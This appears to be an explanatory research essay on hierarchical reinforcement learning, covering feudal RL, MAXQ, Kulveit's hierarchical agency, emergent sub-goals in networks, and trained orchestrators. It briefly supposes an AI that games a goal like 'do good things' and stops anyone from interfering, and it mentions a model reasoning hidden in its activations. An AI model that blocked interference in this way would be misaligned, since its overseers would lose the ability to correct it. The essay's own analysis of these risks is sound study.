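The overtrained rats show that a habit can keep control after it is out of date. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, making the food unattractive changes neither the stored value of pressing the lever nor the variance of that value. The habit system stays in control because its estimate is still the more certain one.

HERAKLES has a milder version of this problem. Its estimator predicts whether the low level will complete a skill, and a skill can be reliable without being worth doing. The high level can still compare whole skills before each call, but it can no longer make choices within a skill. When it collected wood one action at a time, it could switch tasks at every step, whereas after compilation it has to wait for up to 64 steps.

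The low level also has less information about why a choice matters. For example, the scene description might include an instruction not to cut the trees beside a house. A high level that interpreted the instruction correctly could walk to another tree if it were choosing each action itself. If it calls "collect wood" instead, the low level receives only an image and the name of the skill, and may cut the nearest tree even if it is beside the house.

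Carta and colleagues couldn't tell from their experiments how serious this is, because they had removed zombies, hunger and thirst from the game, so nothing urgent ever competed with a skill that was already running.

A language model that has learned to skip its reasoning could fail in the same way. If it detects conflicts between its instructions only when it reasons at length, it will miss them in requests that look routine. A reward for correct answers and low token use penalises these misses only if the training questions include such conflicts.

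The ability to plan can remain after a habit forms. Temporarily or permanently disabling the infralimbic cortex, another prefrontal region, makes overtrained rats sensitive to the value of the food again. HERAKLES, too, can still choose single actions after compiling a skill. A designer could therefore make the agent return to planning whenever its goals or instructions change. But something has to detect the change first, and the person who adds a line about the trees may not know which skills it affects.

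## If the top level has the right goal, do the lower levels serve it?

An agent whose top level has the right goal can still act against that goal, depending on what earns the low level its reward. For example, a low-level controller that earns reward only for collecting wood may cut the wrong tree and still be doing its own job well, because a tree beside the house earns it as much reward as any other.

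### Rewarding obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) proposed rewarding the low level purely for obedience. The agent is modelled on a feudal estate, in which a manager at each level sets tasks for the level below. Under a rule called *reward hiding*, a sub-manager earns reward for carrying out its order, even if the order was a mistake, and earns nothing if it fails, even if the failure helps its manager. Under a second rule, *information hiding*, each level sees the world only in as much detail as its own choices need, and it doesn't know what order its manager was given.

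Reward hiding lets the lower levels learn while the upper levels are still incompetent. A household robot can learn to drive to any room on command before its top level has learned which room contains the cans.

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a 32-by-32 maze with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one, and it learned from a result only if every level below had obeyed. The feudal agent started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but it later overtook Q-learning. The same happened after they moved the goal. They made little effort to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage means little.

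Some of the learned routes were worse than necessary because of how Dayan and Hinton had divided the maze. In one square, for example, the agent went north when south was better. They also noted that a sub-manager with access to the orders given to its manager could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if every sub-manager had that information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and the hierarchy would no longer save any work.

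Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their system is FuN, the older method that HERAKLES outscored in Crafter. It has one manager and one worker, and the manager's goal is a direction in an internal space that the manager learns for itself. The worker's reward for obedience is the average, over the last 10 steps, of

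cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

where s_t is the current position in that space and g_{t−i} is the goal the manager set i steps ago. The cosine is 1 if the agent moved exactly in the requested direction, 0 if it moved at right angles to it and −1 if it moved the opposite way. If the agent moved 3 units in the requested direction and 4 units sideways, the cosine is 0.6.

FuN's worker learns to maximise R + αRᴵ, where R is the reward from the game, Rᴵ is the reward for following the manager, and α is a weight chosen by the designer. The manager learns only from the game's reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, many of the manager's goals matched useful waypoints in the first room.

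When both levels learn together, the manager's experience goes out of date as the worker changes. Suppose a manager orders a clumsy robot to move 5 metres east and the robot manages 2. After more training, the same order produces the full 5 metres, so the old record no longer reflects what the order does. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a system that rewards the worker for getting close to a requested position. HIRO keeps old records usable by rewriting the orders in them. For each record, it compares ten possible orders and keeps the one most likely to make the current worker act as the old worker did, so the 5-metre order might become a 2-metre order.

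With this correction, a simulated four-legged robot learned to push blocks aside and to use one as a bridge in a few million steps, which Nachum and colleagues equate to a few days of real time. The correction is only approximate, because possibly none of the ten orders would reproduce the old actions exactly. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared several ways of rewriting orders in a U-shaped maze. All of them sped up learning, and HIRO's method did better than replacing each order with the state the worker actually reached.

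Researchers now use these systems mostly as a comparison for newer ones. Klissarov and colleagues sort current methods by whether an agent finds its sub-goals in its own experience, in recorded data or with the help of a large pretrained model. A language model can, for example, give feedback on behaviour or write the low level's reward as code. But Klissarov and colleagues still list among the open challenges the problem HIRO addressed, which is that the high level has to learn while the low level changes.

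### The near door and the far door

A worker can carry out every instruction and still reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a robot has to get from a room with two doors to a goal in the next room, and it loses 1 point for each step.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

In the first room, the high level can give only one order, "leave the room". A worker rewarded for leaving as quickly as possible takes the near door, so the robot needs 13 steps instead of 9. Letting the high level choose again at every step removes the semi-Markov losses that Liu and Jing measured, but it wouldn't help here because the high level would only repeat the same order.

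*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) uses a similar maze to distinguish two meanings of "optimal". A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each sub-task is the best one for that sub-task's own reward, given the policies of the sub-tasks below it. The 9-step route is hierarchically optimal, while the 13-step route is only recursively optimal. Dietterich proved that his learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges to a recursively optimal policy, so it can learn a longer route even when the hierarchy allows a shorter one.

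He accepted the weaker guarantee because it makes sub-tasks reusable. A worker that learns to leave the room without regard to what comes next can serve any errand that starts there. It can also ignore facts that don't affect leaving, such as what the robot is carrying, which speeds up learning considerably.

The loss disappears if the worker's reward includes what each exit is worth to the whole task. In the example, the near door is worth −10 and the far door −4. The worker then compares −3 − 10 = −13 with −5 − 4 = −9 and takes the far door.

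Only the difference between the two values matters, so a bonus of 6 for the far door would have the same effect. But the bonus has to be about right. Suppose the robot starts 1 step from the near door and 8 steps from the far one, so the totals are 11 and 12 steps. With a bonus of 6, the worker correctly takes the near door. With a bonus of 8, it takes the far door and wastes a step. The right bonus also changes whenever the goal moves, which makes the worker less reusable.

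An agent can learn these values. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, replaces the guesses with the values it finds, and repeats. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem many times may take as long as solving it once without a hierarchy. A simpler fix is to split the order into "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door", and let the high level learn which works better. HIRO's manager can also make this choice because it orders the worker to a position, but it has far more orders to choose from.

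Mixing rewards, as FuN does, only partly solves the problem. Suppose that the worker earns 1 for reaching the goal and b for leaving the room as instructed, that there is no penalty for steps, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The near door is then worth 0.9³b + 0.9¹³, or about 0.73b + 0.25, and the far door is worth about 0.59b + 0.39. The worker takes the far door only if b is below about 0.96. If the designer sets b higher than that, the worker takes the near door, just as it would if it were rewarded only for leaving the room.

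Badly chosen sub-tasks can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Dietterich gives the example of a robot that can walk back out of the second room, where the goal is. The sub-task there counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the worker for that room sends the robot back to the first room. The first room's worker then sends it into the second room again, and the robot goes back and forth forever, even though both workers complete every sub-task they receive.

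### Specifying how as well as what

The door example counts only steps, but people often also care how an agent carries out a sub-task. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, let a person describe such wishes in ordinary language and turn them into a separate reward for each level:

low-level reward = r_p(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a)

high-level reward = r_opt(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o)

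Here o is the current option and o⁻ is the previous one. The term r_p rewards progress on the sub-task, and r_opt is the task reward collected while the option runs. The two terms with a tilde represent the person's wishes. The low-level term covers how to carry out a sub-task, and the high-level term covers what order the sub-tasks should follow.

Qian and colleagues prove that this pair of rewards can express wishes that a *flat* reward, which depends only on the state and the action, cannot. For example, "fetch a different kind of object from last time" depends on the previous option, and "keep away from the stool while fetching an egg" depends on the current one. The proof applies where the state leaves this information out. If the state recorded the last object delivered, a flat reward could also express the first wish.

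The L2HR method gives a language model (GPT-4o) a description of the task, parts of the environment's code, a list of the options and actions, and the person's wishes. The model writes several candidate low-level rewards as code. L2HR discards code that doesn't run, trains a low-level policy on each remaining candidate, and keeps the policies that complete their sub-tasks well enough. It then repeats the procedure for the high level, using overall task reward as the test. During training, L2HR has no score for how well the agent follows the person's wishes.

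The researchers tried the method in three simulated environments:

- In Rescue World, an agent delivers supplies. It should finish one type of supply before starting the next, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying something.
- In iTHOR, a simulated home, it moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between the two, and keep away from a stool while handling an egg.
- In Kitchen, it makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a given order. The low-level policies here are fixed.

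Each method that used a language model produced 24 candidates per environment. The percentages below are the share of policies that got the highest possible score for the task and the wishes together.

| Environment | Task reward only | With flat reward for the wishes | With a reward for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 93% |

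For the two language-model methods, the percentages exclude candidates that failed to complete the task. The 69% in Rescue World is consistent with 9 successes among the 13 candidates that completed it, which would be 38% of all 24. The 93% in Kitchen is consistent with 13 out of 14, or 54% of all 24. The advantage over flat rewards is large either way, but somebody who used the method once, without checking the result, would succeed much less often than the percentages in the table.

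In Kitchen, a flat reward can in principle express the chopping order, but it has to use coordinates to identify which ingredient the agent is chopping, and only one candidate succeeded. In iTHOR, the flat rewards made the agent worse at avoiding the stool than having no reward for avoiding it (an average score of −35.2, compared with −23.4). The generated code penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg, so it had no effect on the walk in between. With a reward for each level, the average score was −3.8.

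Thirty people also watched videos from Rescue World or Kitchen and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the wishes. For finishing one type of supply first, agents with a reward for each level averaged 4.76 and those with flat rewards 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two methods got similar ratings for avoiding hazards, probably because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying something.

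In the door example, L2HR would let a designer write "use the far door when leaving" into the worker's reward, but the designer would have to know that the far door is better. The low-level reward depends on the current sub-task and not on the next one, so the instruction would hurt performance if the goal moved next to the near door. L2HR makes it easier to specify preferences at both levels, but people still have to work out how much one level's choices help the other.

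### Is there a theory of agents made of agents?

Both rewards in the door example are written down, so we can calculate how much the conflict between the levels reduces performance. In many systems, the parts' aims are not written down. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical account of agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments or a state and its citizens. Kulveit counts something as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. A corporation often passes this test, while a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't.

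Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. First, it should describe the whole and its parts with the same type of object, so it applies at any scale. A theory in which agents vote and the outcome is a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Second, it should be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects should represent something like intentions. He finds existing candidates fall short. Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, suit actions better than beliefs or goals. He prefers active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action as changes in belief.

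Kulveit's main comparison is with game theory. People understood much about conflict and cooperation before von Neumann, but the knowledge was scattered across military strategy, gambling and ethics. Kulveit hopes for a similar unification here, and thinks it would help with AI systems in which training has produced parts that track different aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. He also wants the theory to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, since some people handle inner conflict by suppressing their own motives and others by reconciling them.

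The door example gives this argument only limited support. Dietterich's framework already describes sub-tasks at every level as the same type of decision problem, and it fully explains the four lost steps. But it leaves out things Kulveit wants. In Dietterich's framework, the worker has no beliefs about the level above it, and the high level can't have the goal of making the worker more loyal. The case for a new theory therefore depends on systems in which such beliefs and goals matter.

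A commenter on Kulveit's post asked whether the key question was still whether the agents at the top are aligned. Kulveit answered that the "top" in his sense need not be the most powerful part. A university's tea appreciation society is made up of its members, and so stands above them in the hierarchy, but it has little power over them. In the same sense, the top of the door robot is the whole robot, not the controller that gives the orders.

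The commenter's view fails in the door example even if "the top" means the controller that gives the orders, because that controller has exactly the right goal and the robot still takes 13 steps. The view is more plausible if the top level can also predict how its workers behave and can change their rewards or give them more detailed orders.

The same commenter objected that several agents are a very poor model of a human mind, and said the idea was more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They expected the first artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, to have components with different tendencies that don't deserve to be called agents. Kulveit had said he expects that such a system can reasonably be modelled as a composite, as a human mind can. Neither offered evidence that would settle this. The door problem arises either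 way, because a worker that is just a table of directions makes the robot waste the same four steps as one with beliefs and plans. If the commenter is right, a theory of intentions at every level may be unnecessary, but the parts of a system can still work against each other.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attempts a formal account of the kind Kulveit asks for. It represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and combines subagents by *logarithmic pooling*:

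P(x) ∝ P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × …

where each w is a subagent's weight. Suppose two subagents have weights of ½, and one gives the far door a probability of 80% while the other gives it 50%. The combined agent gives it 67%.

In this framework, a subagent that fits its parent's aims can still conflict with a group the parent belongs to. A desire to sleep may serve a person well but make their team less productive. The paper also proves that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents. In the door example, subagents at 89% and 33% would also combine to 67%, although the second one now prefers the near door. Because a model with several agents can always be made to fit, a good fit doesn't show that the system really has those parts, and the combined probabilities don't show whether the parts disagree.

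### Goodhart's law in layered planning

A lower level that ignores the final goal has so far been a source of loss, but it may also protect against *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once somebody tries hard to maximise it. An AI with the goal "do good things" might look for the easiest outcome that technically counts as good, and then stop anyone from interfering.

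Steiner, in *Hierarchical planning*, suggests that layered planning could limit this danger. He describes a *context agent*, which plans in a series of small models of the world called contexts, each with its own states, actions and reward. When the agent chooses an action such as "go to the shop", it moves to a more detailed context in which getting to the shop is the goal. It continues until it reaches a physical movement, makes it, and then plans again from the start. The contexts don't have to form a strict hierarchy. A cyclist whose light fails on the way to the shop can plan to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the shop" with a different purpose.

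In such an agent, "do good things" might lead to a context for choosing a cause, then to one for fighting malaria, and then to curing malaria. The agent never searches through every possible way of scoring well on "good". The contexts also supply common sense. "Get some groceries" leads to a context for shopping, not one for robbing the neighbours. Steiner admits that the contexts would have to contain a lot of information learned from people, and that an agent's real aims could be partly hidden in the rules that connect its contexts.

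A commenter objected that this amounts to telling the agent not to think creatively. Steiner replied that a context agent can still choose an action such as "design a new solution" and can find surprising plans within a complicated context. He considers it an advantage that each reward applies only within its own context.

A context agent would also have the door problem. "Leave the room" opens a context in which being outside is the goal, so the agent takes the near door unless that context also assigns values to the exits. On Steiner's view, four wasted steps may be acceptable in exchange for a lower level that doesn't search for extreme ways to serve the top goal.

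But the lower level still searches for the best way to serve its own goal. Suppose the first room also has a closed window 2 steps away, and climbing out through broken glass counts as leaving. A worker rewarded only for leaving quickly will break the window. The agent avoids this only if the context for leaving rooms excludes windows as exits or penalises breaking them. A context learned from people would probably exclude windows, since people rarely consider them. An agent that finds both doors on fire would then need the "design a new solution" action. Layered planning replaces one large search with many small ones, each of which needs a goal that is safe to pursue.

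### Can an observer deduce the goal of the whole?

If the parts of a system have their own aims, it may be unclear what the system as a whole is trying to do. Suppose investors set up a company to maximise their returns, and its staff also arrange things to make their own work more pleasant. An observer could describe the company as pursuing profit inefficiently or as pursuing both profit and pleasant work well, and its behaviour would fit either description.

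An agent's internal structure can help show whether a lower level has a different goal or a false belief. For example, a robot that has to put a box into storage might first need to move a second box out of the way, and might turn on some music before gripping it. If its gripping program lists music as a way of getting hold of boxes, the program has one goal and a false belief. If the program has two goals, gripping the box and enjoyment, then it chose the music deliberately, and its aims differ from those of the rest of the robot. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but anyone who can read the program can tell them apart.

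Even the full program may not show what the whole robot's goal is. The top level's goal is to get the box into storage, but one of the robot's parts also has music as a goal. Knowing how the system treats that difference would help. If another part of the robot reviews the programs and deletes any goal unrelated to storage, it is reasonable to call the music a fault. A company with a department that protects working conditions, even at some cost to profit, is different because it maintains its staff's aims on purpose.

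The same problem arises with the door robot if it takes the near door, which makes its route four steps longer. Its high level may prefer the longer route or wrongly believe it is shorter, or its worker may be rewarded for leaving. The reward code would show which explanation is right, but not whether the extra steps are a mistake, since the designers may have noticed them and kept the worker because it can be reused for other errands.

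## Can levels of control form inside a single network?

The designers of the robot with two doors decided where its high level ended and its worker began. A language model is one large network that produces one token at a time, and nobody assigns planning to one part of it and execution to another. Levels of control might still form inside the network during training, and two groups of researchers have reported signs of them.

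### Sub-goals in a model trained to predict

A sequence model, such as a language model, passes its input through a stack of layers. The *residual stream* is the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each layer computes a result from this list and adds it to the list, so changing the numbers halfway through the stack affects everything the later layers compute.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for sub-goals in this stream. They trained a base model to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings showed what each expert saw and did, but not its reward or goal.

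The experts had to step on coloured squares in a set order. One version takes place on a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours. The colours always come in the same four pairs, and each pair is a sub-goal. Each training task has three pairs. The test task has six, and none of its changes from one pair to the next occur in training. In the other version, the agent controls the eight joints of the "ant", a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each training task has three colours and the test task has four, again with unfamiliar changes between them. In both versions, stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it completes the whole sequence.

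The base model had learned more than single actions. In the grid, a probe (a small classifier that reads the activations) identified the current pair about 50% of the time from the middle layers onwards, compared with about 30% in earlier layers and 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy was unlikely because paths to different colours often begin with the same steps.

To find out whether these sub-goals could direct behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate matrix U for each one, which changes the stream e to

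e + Ue

Switching the matrices on in the right order let the base model complete the new, longer sequences at a high rate without retraining. Steering worked best in the middle of the network, although a probe could read the sub-goals up to the last layer. A layer where a probe can read a sub-goal is therefore not always a good place to change it.

### A gate that learns when to switch

In that test, the researchers chose each matrix by hand. They then froze the base model and added another network, the *metacontroller*, which had to learn without labels which matrix to apply and when. At each step, its encoder proposes a code z̃, a list of eight numbers that can stand for a sub-goal. A gate β, between 0 and 1, mixes the proposal with the code already in use:

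zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

A decoder turns the result into a matrix U. The gate keeps the old code when β is 0 and replaces it with the new one when β is 1, so it serves as an option's termination function.

During this training, the encoder sees the whole recording, including the future, since only later steps reveal which colour the expert was heading for. It could exploit this by simply passing on each coming action. A penalty makes that costly. At each step, the metacontroller tries to minimise

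−log P(the expert's action) + αD

where D measures how far the encoder's distribution of proposals departs from a fixed bell curve, and α sets the strength of the penalty. While the gate is closed, a proposal has no effect, so the encoder can leave it at the bell curve and avoid the penalty. One informative proposal per sub-goal then costs much less than one per step.

After training, the gate stayed close to 0 or 1 and opened when the expert switched to a new sub-goal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between the two as essentially perfect, even for the ant, whose movements are continuous.

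The evidence that each code stands for a particular sub-goal is weaker. The researchers collected codes that had led the ant to a particular colour, such as blue, and applied them 30 steps into other runs, which raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. In another test, they tried to steer the ant to one colour straight after another in an order absent from its training, and success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes carry over to new situations, but most attempts still failed.

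Freezing the base model was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the gate usually opened only once, at the start. This is probably because a base model that can still change can learn to follow a whole route from one code, whereas a frozen one responds only to the sub-goals it already represents. Only the ant comparison isolates the effect of freezing, because both versions started from the same trained base model. The grid comparison also removed the base model's earlier training.

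The strength of the penalty also matters, since the switches matched the sub-goals only within a range of values for α. For the later experiments, Kobayashi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best results on the final task. The final reward therefore influenced which version of the metacontroller they used, although the metacontroller received no sub-goal labels.

### Internal RL

The encoder needs a task's future steps as input, and these aren't available for a new task, so a small policy replaces it. This policy reads the residual stream and picks a code, which stays in use until the gate opens and the policy picks again. The base model, gate and decoder are frozen and form part of the policy's environment. Kobayashi and colleagues call this *internal RL* because reinforcement learning acts on the codes inside the network rather than on single outputs.

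They compared it with a version of GRPO, a standard method for training language models, which has a model make many attempts and reinforces those that score above the average. GRPO failed when applied to the base model's single actions, because the model completed the test sequence only about once in a million attempts, which left almost nothing to reinforce. Choosing whole sub-goals makes the search much smaller. With four pairs and six places to fill, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so an agent that picked pairs at random and always reached them would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts.

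Internal RL's median success rate over 30 runs was high in both environments. The ant's rate is relative to the expert's, which completed the test task only 70% of the time. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million attempts. These included the metacontroller trained together with its base model, and CompILE, an older method that looks for sub-goals in the raw recordings instead of in a model's activations.

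In another failed version, the researchers forced the gate open at every step. This agent succeeded fairly often at the start, so varying the codes helped it explore, but it didn't improve. It used a new code at every step and received only one reward at the end, which made it hard to learn which codes had helped. Using one code per sub-goal leaves far fewer choices to evaluate.

### What emerged and what the researchers added

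The base model formed sub-goals just from being trained to predict actions, and the timing of the switches was also learned. But the researchers added the network that chooses between sub-goals and the rule that keeps a code in force, and they chose where the steering enters. They also built the tasks out of reusable sub-goals and gave the metacontroller recordings of nearly optimal behaviour. It found the sub-goals less well without those recordings. On its own, the base model mostly repeated the sequences it had seen. The experiment therefore shows that a low level that responds to sub-goals can form inside a network, but the high level that recombines them came from outside it.

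The base models had only a few layers, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave tests on large language models to future work. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries a related idea in language models. The system collects steering directions from successful reasoning and injects them at selected moments, so it also relies on an added controller.

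Designers can also supply only the switch between modes of reasoning. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes a language model that writes a special marker before it reasons in its activations instead of in words. After reinforcement learning, the model used this hidden reasoning half as often, and its accuracy when using it was 12.6 points higher. The model may have learned when hidden reasoning helps, or it may have reserved it for easier questions.

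### From procedure to strategy in language models

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for levels without adding a controller. They divided the text that language models write while solving mathematical problems into *planning tokens*, such as those in "let's try a different approach", and *execution tokens*, such as those in a calculation.

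The planning tokens come from phrases of three to five words in a large set of correct solutions. Phrases with similar meanings are grouped, and the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions are kept, because a phrase that helps organise an argument should turn up in many different problems. A token counts as planning if it belongs to one of these phrases, and as execution otherwise.

This test is rough because the published list includes "let's consider another case" but also "so", "but", "now" and "okay", which often don't organise the reasoning. Removing a random 30% of the phrases left the main trends unchanged. This shows that the list doesn't need to be complete, but it doesn't show that the phrases mark real plans.

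Wang and colleagues then followed several models through training with GRPO. Early on, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. Later, their planning phrases became more varied, and their answers became longer and more accurate. The researchers measure variety by *entropy*, which is 2 bits for a model that uses four phrases equally often and 3 bits for one that uses eight equally often. They conclude that reinforcement learning first makes procedural steps reliable and then improves strategy.

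Not every model went through both phases. Some stronger models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, showed little or no procedural phase, perhaps because they could already calculate reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Base became more certain of its procedural steps but never moved on to exploring strategies, and its performance stopped improving and then declined.

Their training method, HICRA, changes how much credit planning tokens receive. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit A, which is the answer's reward minus the average for the group. HICRA replaces this, for planning tokens only, with

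A + 0.2 × |A|

Suppose a model writes four answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, A is 0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. Planning tokens get 0.6 and −0.4 instead, so training reinforces them more in correct answers and discourages them less in wrong ones.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training with GRPO and with HICRA. AIME is a competition for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 mostly easier problems.

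| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.5 → 73.1 | 60.0 → 65.1 | 96.2 → 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.9 → 31.0 | 23.8 → 27.6 | 83.0 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 16.3 → 18.8 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 77.6 → 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.9 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 53.0 → 54.8 |

HICRA usually helped the Qwen models but did little for Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest that better strategy doesn't help a model much if it can't carry the strategy out reliably. The gains are also smaller than they look, because each AIME year has only 30 problems, so 5 points is equivalent to one and a half problems. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an earlier training recipe called ORZ, which doesn't single out planning tokens, scored exactly the same as HICRA on four of the six tests.

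HICRA also encourages the listed phrases whether or not they help. If a phrase appears once in each of the four answers above, GRPO's credits cancel out, but HICRA's add up to 0.4. A wider variety of planning phrases after HICRA training may therefore be partly a direct effect of the formula.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found nearly the opposite, that GRPO mainly improved execution and had less effect on planning. They had a language model list the essential steps of each MATH-500 problem, then check whether an answer included all of them and whether it carried them out correctly. GRPO also did not noticeably increase the number of problems a model could solve at least once in 64 attempts.

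The two groups mean different things by planning. A model can use a wider variety of phrases for changing its approach without finding the right approach more often. The choice of problems also matters, because even the smallest model Qin and colleagues tested usually had a valid plan for MATH-500 problems, which left little room to improve. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify failed answers, they did find that strategic errors fell more than other errors. The order of the two phases may therefore depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

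### Does the network use the hierarchy?

A reader can divide almost any long solution into plans and details, even if the network that wrote it has no such division. A phrase like "Let's try a different approach" may cause a change of direction or only reflect one that earlier computation had already settled. Wang and colleagues' trends are consistent with both possibilities. So are HICRA's gains, because HICRA changes training but doesn't test what a phrase does in the finished model.

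Even a built-in hierarchy may matter less than it seems. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a puzzle-solving network with a fast low-level module and a slow high-level one. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a version with only the fast module, made larger and updated at every step, performed similarly. *Mela* (2026) reports that a single-network successor scored higher than the original.

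But a network can use a hierarchy it doesn't need. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports experiments that altered the internal state of each module in a trained network. In Sudoku, the solution was mostly in the slow module. In mazes, replacing the fast module's state from the fourth step onwards cut the share of valid paths by 43% to 56%, while replacing the slow module's state had little effect until the final output. The two modules do have separate roles, but these depend on the task rather than on the names the designers gave the modules.

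To show that a network has formed its own levels of control, researchers would have to change its internal sub-goal without changing anything else. If the sub-goal is part of a real hierarchy, the network should pursue the new one for many steps with its usual skill. If researchers instead disturb a single action, the network should correct itself and return to the same sub-goal. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect. In a language model, researchers could also keep a planning phrase in the text but alter the corresponding activations, to see whether the reasoning that follows depends on the words or on the internal state.

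Kobayashi and colleagues' injected codes partly meet this standard, since they redirected the ant for many steps, but they did so through the added metacontroller. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting states in ordinary language models by sorting the changes in activations between sentences into a few recurring patterns. A Llama model trained to reason kept the same pattern from one sentence to the next 82% of the time, compared with 70% for its base model, so a pattern lasted about 5.6 sentences instead of 3.3. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such increase.

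When Harrasse and colleagues assigned the patterns to the wrong sentences, their predictions of the activations got worse. This shows that the patterns differ, but it tests the researchers' description rather than the network's behaviour. Transplanting the reasoning model's patterns into the base model is a better test, and it improved the base model's performance on hard problems. This improvement doesn't show that one level sets sub-goals for another, since a lasting state could be a style of reasoning rather than a sub-goal.

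The clearest case of planning without an added controller is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found plans in the agent's activations and showed that altering them changed its behaviour. The agent began to benefit from extra computing time at about the point in training when the plans appeared. This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan by itself, but weaker evidence that separate levels form inside it. The planning resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once, which doesn't need one part of the network to give sub-goals to another.

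## How do language-model orchestrators learn to divide and delegate work?

In many current AI systems, the levels of control are separate language models. One model, the *orchestrator*, splits a task into parts and assigns them to other models, its *sub-agents*, which complete them and return the results. For example, to compare the prices and warranties of 12 heat pumps for a user, an orchestrator could assign three heat pumps to each of four sub-agents and then combine their findings in one table.

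Most orchestrators still divide work according to handwritten prompts and rules, as Liu, Luo and colleagues note in *E3-ORCH* (2026). Several groups now train the orchestrator instead, using results to teach it when delegation is worthwhile.

### Five decisions

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create (or *spawn*) a sub-agent, which one to give a task to, what to tell it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Researchers have made more progress on some of these than on others.

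The orchestrator could look up all 12 heat pumps itself instead of spawning four other models. That would take longer, but it would save the effort of explaining the task to them. The best-documented attempt to train an orchestrator to make this choice is Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm, described below.

Zhang describes Puppeteer, which trains an orchestrator to pick among sub-agents that don't change during training. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) presents ParaManager, which first imitates successful runs, including some in which the orchestrator recovered from a failed call, and then learns by trial and error from rewards for accuracy, format, diversity and efficiency. ParaManager picks sub-agents and tools from a single list, so it can call a search engine directly when a sub-agent would add nothing.

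Sub-agents may do better when the orchestrator chooses what background to give them. In Ruan, Xu and colleagues' system *AORCHESTRA* (2026), each delegation specifies an instruction, the background the sub-agent needs, the tools it may use, and the model that will do the work. In a test on 50 tasks, sub-agents reportedly solved 96% with background chosen by the orchestrator, 86% with no background, and 84% when they received everything. However, the paper's scores for each difficulty level add up to 92%, 84% and 84%, so the real advantage may be four tasks out of 50.

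Most systems combine results by having a language model summarise them. Zhang points out that such summaries lose information and don't record how reliable each claim is. If one sub-agent read a warranty in the manual and another guessed it from a similar product, both may appear equally certain in the summary.

### Learning when to stop

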